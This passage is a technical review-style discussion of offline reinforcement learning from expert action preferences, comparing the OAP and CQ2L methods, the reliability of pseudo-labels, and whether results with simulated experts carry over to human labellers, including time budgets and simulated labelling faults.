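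A language model labels pairs using general knowledge of the task. That knowledge may include the fact that a robot arm should move towards a button, but not that a particular doctor avoids a drug because of its side effects. A few human answers would still be needed to correct or guide the model on such preferences. Tu and colleagues used comparisons of trajectories. Judging a single action would be harder because the text would not include what happened next.

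### Are pseudo-labels reliable for continuous actions?

Zhou and colleagues left the ranker out of CQ2L because they doubt that a model trained on a limited number of answers can capture complex preferences, especially when actions are continuous. A continuous action can change by any amount, so a ranker has to predict how preferences vary between the actions the expert has judged, as well as which of a few options is best. They also object to the extra computation. In CQ2L, a state without an answer keeps its dataset action.

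OAP's ablation is evidence against the general form of this objection, because the ranker raised the average by 14 points on the Gym tasks, which have continuous actions. Zhou and colleagues tested CQ2L without its filter and without its varying constraint, but never with a ranker. Its good scores show that a learner can use answers well without pseudo-labels, but not that pseudo-labels would have made CQ2L worse.

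Both groups could be right about their own algorithms. In OAP, a wrong pseudo-label moves the policy's target to a worse action. In CQ2L, it would raise that action's estimated value, and the updates could carry the error back to earlier states. A mistake would therefore do more harm in CQ2L, and a label would need higher confidence to justify it. The same ranker might be accurate enough for OAP but not for CQ2L. Zhou and colleagues did find that OAP performed badly when they built it on CQL, but OAP also chooses very distant pairs, so the ranker may not have been the cause.

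A test to settle the matter would run both base algorithms, TD3+BC and CQL, on the same datasets with the same simulated expert, query rule and budget. Each would have five versions:

- no pseudo-labels
- a pseudo-label in every state without an answer
- pseudo-labels only above a confidence threshold
- the simulated expert's own answers in every state
- the simulated expert's answers in every state, with as many reversed at random as the ranker gets wrong

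The fourth version would show the most that perfect pseudo-labels could add. The fifth would be as accurate as the ranker but wouldn't repeat the same errors across similar states. If it did much better than the ranker, those repeated errors would be the problem, and raising the ranker's average accuracy might not fix it.

Because the expert is a program, researchers could also easily check every pseudo-label and measure accuracy separately for near and distant pairs, and for familiar and unfamiliar actions. If Zhou and colleagues' objection is right, accuracy will fall towards 50 per cent for pairs unlike those the expert has judged, and CQL will do better without the pseudo-labels. The test should include AntMaze, where neither group has measured the effect of a ranker, and budgets of 1,000 and 10,000 queries as well as 100,000. A ranker that works with 100,000 answers may not work with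 the smaller number a person can supply.

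## Whether results with simulated experts hold for people

Simulated experts, not people, answered the queries in the experiments on OAP and CQ2L. The researchers first had to train a strong policy to get the Q-values that these experts compared, and how they trained it affects what the results mean.

### Where the simulated experts came from

For the Gym and Adroit tasks, Yang and colleagues trained the expert with SAC for 3 million steps in the simulator, using the true rewards. Purely online training fails in AntMaze, so they trained that expert with IQL for a million steps on the dataset and then a million in the simulator. Zhou and colleagues also used an offline-to-online algorithm.

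OAP and CQ2L are meant to avoid interaction with the environment, but their simulated experts depended on it. OAP's Gym experts took 3 million steps, 30 times the 100,000 that Yang and colleagues allowed for online fine-tuning. The results therefore don't show that OAP needs less interaction in total. Anyone who had such an expert for a real task would also have little reason to train another policy. On the hopping task, for example, the expert scored 110, while OAP scored below 100 on every dataset.

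The objection is weaker if the expert gained its experience elsewhere. A senior doctor has already treated thousands of patients, and asking for their judgement puts no new patient at risk. In this case, the experiments show how much a learner can gain from an expert who can already give good answers. Yang and colleagues also have in mind a company's proprietary model that outsiders can query but not copy, in which case a program is a realistic expert.

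A simulated expert also has an advantage over a doctor because it learned from the same reward function that later scored the learner. Its answers therefore favour actions that score well, apart from estimation errors. A doctor may care about side effects that the recorded reward leaves out, so a policy learned from the doctor's answers could treat patients better but score lower.

### A test with poor experts

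Yang and colleagues also tried weaker experts on the hopper-medium and hopper-medium-replay datasets. Even when the expert's own policy scored below 50, OAP improved the learner more than online fine-tuning did. They conclude that OAP is highly tolerant of wrong answers.

Offline training alone scores above 55 on both datasets, so the learner benefited from an expert that performed worse than it did. But Yang and colleagues chose the tasks on which OAP works best. With a good expert, OAP gained 26 and 41 points over offline training on these two datasets, and at most 13 on any other Gym dataset. OAP had little success in the large mazes, where the usual expert reached the goal only 47 and 34 times in 100, although the base algorithm also failed there without an expert.

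A policy's score does not measure how many of its comparisons are wrong. Suppose three actions are worth 10, 8 and 2, and a weak value function estimates them at 7, 9 and 1. The policy mistakenly takes the second action, but the value function still ranks two of the three pairs correctly. OAP's queries compare actions that are far apart, which may often be the easier pairs to rank.

A weak value function also makes consistent mistakes. It gives the same answer to a query every time, and its preferences never form a cycle. A tired doctor may answer the same query differently in the evening and make more mistakes in the last batch than in the first. A ranker can average out such errors when it has many answers about similar patients, but with few answers it may learn them as if they were real preferences.

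A short-sighted doctor consistently favours whatever works quickly. The poor experts in the test had learned to estimate total future reward, however badly, so we can learn little from the test about someone who ignores the future. OAP's error bound doesn't resolve this, because it assumes that one fixed value function produces all the answers.

### The time a budget takes

At five seconds per answer, 100,000 answers take about 139 hours, or three and a half 40-hour weeks. Five seconds is realistic for short video clips. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which people taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with 900 comparisons in less than an hour, or about four seconds each. A doctor comparing treatments would need longer, at least to read the patient's record. At one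 minute per answer, OAP's 100,000 answers would take 1,667 hours, or about 42 weeks.

A human expert would also spend time waiting between rounds of queries. OAP makes its queries in ten rounds. At five seconds per answer, each round would take the expert nearly 14 hours, followed by a wait while the next 100,000 training steps run. In an experiment by Kompatscher and colleagues, people gave feedback in three-minute rounds with about two minutes of retraining after each, so a 35-minute session included only 21 minutes of judging.

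Researchers collect far fewer answers from real people than from simulated experts. In the robot experiments of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person answered 700 queries per task, which would take 58 minutes at five seconds each. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) used up to 6,800 labels per game, which would take about nine and a half hours at the same rate. Muslimani and Taylor asked for only 40 or 48 answers per run on two simple balancing tasks, which they chose because an agent could learn them from so few answers.

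These people compared clips, so their answers are not equivalent to answers about actions. Still, OAP's budget is more than 140 times the 700 answers in the robot experiments. If OAP had only 700 answers for a dataset of a million steps, its ranker would have to supply more than 1,400 pseudo-labels for each real answer.

### Simulating human faults

Researchers use simulated experts partly because they cannot measure what a person wants. If a program answers according to a known reward, researchers can check how much of that reward the agent earns, and they get the answers immediately. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, keeps these advantages but adds faults to the answers because people are not perfectly rational.

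Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, apply five of these faults to every query. Their simulated users compare clips of 25 steps:

| Fault | How the program answers | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sightedness | It gives more weight to the end of a clip | Each step counts 0.9 times as much as the next |
| Skipped query | It gives no answer if both clips are poor | Both score less than 10% of the average clip |
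| Tie | It calls the clips equal if their scores are close | They differ by less than 10% of the average score |
| Randomness | It follows a logistic curve | The curve multiplies the difference by 12 |
| Mistake | It reverses its answer | Probability of 10% |

With these settings, the first step of a clip has 8 per cent of the weight of the last step. The program then applies the remaining faults in the order shown.

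Together, the faults are milder than they look. If the average clip scores 2, the program calls two clips equal when their scores differ by less than 0.2, and chooses between them otherwise. At a difference of 0.2, it would pick the better clip 92 per cent of the time under the logistic curve alone, and the random reversals lower this to 83 per cent. When the difference is clear, it picks the better clip 90 per cent of the time. The learner therefore never trains on choices that were close to a coin toss, whereas a person who feels obliged to pick a winner would produce many of them.

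Kim and Choi use these answers to train robots for users with different tastes, such as a preferred running speed. With 12 simulated users, the faults lowered their method's average satisfaction score from 0.514 to 0.386 on one task and raised it slightly on the other three. But they trained every reward model until it predicted at least 90 per cent of the fault-free answers correctly. A learner can reach that accuracy despite the faults only if it has enough answers, so the test provides little evidence about learning from few answers. Kim and Choi leave feedback from real users to future work.

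People differ from simulated experts in several ways, of which random errors are the easiest to simulate. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) also lists the form of the answers and the small number people can give. Its experiments cover only random errors, under which performance declined gradually.

### Faults in comparisons of single actions

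Most of the standard faults are easy to simulate with action preferences. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) already simulates randomness by drawing each answer from the Bradley–Terry model applied to the optimal advantages of the two actions. Unlike OAP's expert, its simulated expert sometimes picks the action with the lower advantage. A researcher could add mistakes to OAP by reversing some of the answers. After a skipped query or a tie, the learner could keep the dataset action as its target.

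Short-sightedness needs a new definition for action comparisons. In the table, it means remembering the end of a clip best, but a single action has no later steps to overweight. A person comparing actions is short-sighted if they neglect distant consequences, which a program could imitate by using a lower discount factor. Suppose one treatment brings a reward of 1 now and another brings 3 after ten steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the delayed reward is worth 2.7 and the expert prefers the second treatment, but with a factor of 0.8 it is worth only 0.3 and the expert prefers the first.

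None of these faults involves a person's beliefs about the learner. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affected their preferences, and simple interventions changed those beliefs. In its simulations, it was often a mistake for the labeller to assume that the agent would act optimally. In the earlier choice between a safe reward and a difficult manoeuvre, for example, a person who overrates the learner recommends the manoeuvre too soon. OAP's expert judges every action by the same fixed Q-values, so experiments with it cannot reveal this problem. A human expert could be more helpful after watching the current policy act.

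### How people compare with simulated experts

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared the usual simulated labeller with a crowd of people on tasks that involved making a simulated body stand, walk and run. Human feedback gave better performance than simulated feedback early in training, but worse performance at the end. This may be because people readily notice a first clumsy attempt at walking but cannot see small differences between two good walks. If so, people would find OAP's queries hard to answer, because they concern single movements by a policy that has already trained for 100,000 steps.

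Training only on pairs that people largely agreed on did not meaningfully improve the policy. This suggests that disagreement was not the main obstacle, though the filter may also discard the close pairs a learner would gain most from. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that simulated labellers are good enough for developing methods and testing their components. That supports using them to compare two versions of OAP, but either version might score differently with people.

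Earlier results in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* are broadly similar. Human answers were between half as efficient as simulated ones and equally efficient, depending on the task, except on one task with a four-legged robot, where they were clearly better. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this apparently gave the agent useful guidance that the true reward lacked. However, the human results come from a single run per task, and one of the researchers gave the answers for two of the eight tasks.

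In the Atari experiments, people mislabelled between 5 and 10 per cent of pairs. When the researchers gave a simulated labeller similar error rates, performance barely changed in most games but dropped significantly in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The effect of labelling errors therefore depends on the task, and an average error rate is a poor guide to it.

Muslimani and Taylor tested their method, which first trains the reward model on random behaviour, with 16 people. It significantly outperformed PEBBLE on both balancing tasks, in either learning speed or final performance. On one, it did about equally well with human and simulated teachers. This is encouraging for learning from few comparisons, but the tasks were easy and 12 of the 16 people had a background in AI or machine learning. Muslimani and Taylor also surveyed 45 studies of preference learning published between 2012 and 2024. Fewer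 than half included tests with anyone other than the authors.

A human test also has to keep the labellers' expectations from affecting the result. *RIME* (2024) has a good design for this. Five people each labelled clips for two algorithms at once, and the program shuffled the clips so that nobody knew which algorithm had produced each one.

### Getting more from each minute

Kompatscher and colleagues tried to speed up human judgement with an interface that groups similar clips. The user picks two groups, removes any clips that don't belong, and says which group is better. If the groups contain five and eight clips, the program creates eight pairs that together include every clip, and applies the user's answer to each pair.

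Ten people who use reinforcement learning in their work spent 21 minutes with this interface and 21 minutes comparing single pairs. They were trying to make a simulated robot hop to the right. With groups, they produced 86.7 per cent more preferences, and the error rate fell from 12.8 to 10.8 per cent. They therefore supplied about 91 per cent more correct preferences in the same time, though preferences derived from the same judgement are not independent evidence. However, working with groups took more mental effort than comparing single pairs.

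The resulting policies earned an average reward of 1,043 with groups and 648 with pairs, but with only ten people the difference was not statistically significant. The 69 per cent improvement in the paper's abstract comes from simulated users, who chose groups by their true average rewards. When Kompatscher and colleagues gave both kinds of simulated user the same number of preferences, the difference was no longer significant.

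An interface for action preferences could group states instead. A doctor might see twenty similar patients whose records show they received the fluid but for whom the policy recommends the drug, and choose the better treatment for the group. The doctor could remove the patients with kidney failure before choosing, which would prevent some of a ranker's repeated errors.

### Actions that people cannot judge

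A doctor can compare a drug with intravenous fluid because both are familiar, but many of OAP's queries concern joint torques, the turning forces that a robot's motors apply. The simulated walker has six hinges, so a person would have to decide which of two lists of six numbers is better for a body in a particular pose. Each action lasts a small fraction of a second, and even an engineer would probably have to guess. In the study by Kompatscher and colleagues, people judged videos of movement, not torques.

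One remedy is to show the expert what each action leads to. For each of the two actions, the program sets a simulator to the recorded state, applies the action, lets a policy continue for a few seconds and saves the result as a clip. The expert can then compare the clips without having to predict anything. Because both clips start in the same state and differ only in the first action, the learning algorithm can attribute the expert's preference to that action, which it can't do with an ordinary comparison of trajectories.

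The designer has to choose whether a strong policy or the learner's own policy takes over after the first action, and that choice determines which long-run meaning of "better" the viewer's answer reflects. Chance can also mislead the viewer. If the learner succeeds at the difficult manoeuvre only half the time, the manoeuvre would still look like the better choice in half of all single clips. Showing several clips of each action would help but take more viewing time.

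The expert may also be unable to see the effect of a single torque. The program could hold each action for several steps, but the expert would then be judging a longer movement than the one the learner chooses. If viewing and comparing two clips takes ten seconds, the comparisons in OAP's budget would take 278 hours.

The main difficulty is that this remedy needs a simulator. If an accurate simulator were available, the agent could train in it instead. A model learned from the dataset would be least reliable for out-of-distribution actions, which are the ones OAP most often queries.

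### Comparing outcomes instead of treatments

In medicine, researchers can estimate outcomes from patient records and ask doctors only how to value them. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (Giordani, Even and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for Parkinson's disease, where a treatment may reduce tremor but worsen memory. A clinician sees the patient's sex, age group and time since diagnosis, along with two profiles that each contain scores for 13 symptoms and complications, but isn't shown which treatment produced which profile.

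The method then averages the preferences over the outcomes that each treatment is likely to produce. Suppose each of two treatments has two equally likely outcomes, which gives four possible pairings. If clinicians would prefer the first treatment's outcome in 90, 60, 70 and 20 per cent of cases for these pairings, the average is 60 per cent, so the method recommends the first treatment. It chooses queries for what they are expected to reveal about this average, and skips those about preferences that would not affect the choice of treatment.

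The clinicians in this study were simulated. A program answered between 20 and 150 queries using a weighted sum of the symptoms, with weights that Giordani and colleagues had chosen. When the treatments differed moderately, 80 queries chosen by their method gave a smaller error than 120 chosen by a standard rule for learning the preferences as a whole. When the treatments had nearly identical effects, the two rules did equally well. A real clinician could answer this many queries, but the study does not show how consistently a clinician could weigh 13 scores at once. Giordani and colleagues warn that longer profiles may be too hard to compare.

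Their approach also assumes that every type of patient had some chance of receiving either treatment, because otherwise the records would have no outcomes of one treatment to show. In offline learning, this favours CQ2L's rule, which limits questions to familiar actions, over OAP's, which prioritises the most distant ones.

If neither a simulator nor good records are available, the designer can choose larger actions that people already understand, such as changing lanes or slowing down. People can also correct a robot's movements without judging torques, as the operators in the OHP-RL experiments did when they took the controls. A test on a physical robot may still use a simulated expert, as Myers and colleagues' test of a robot arm did.
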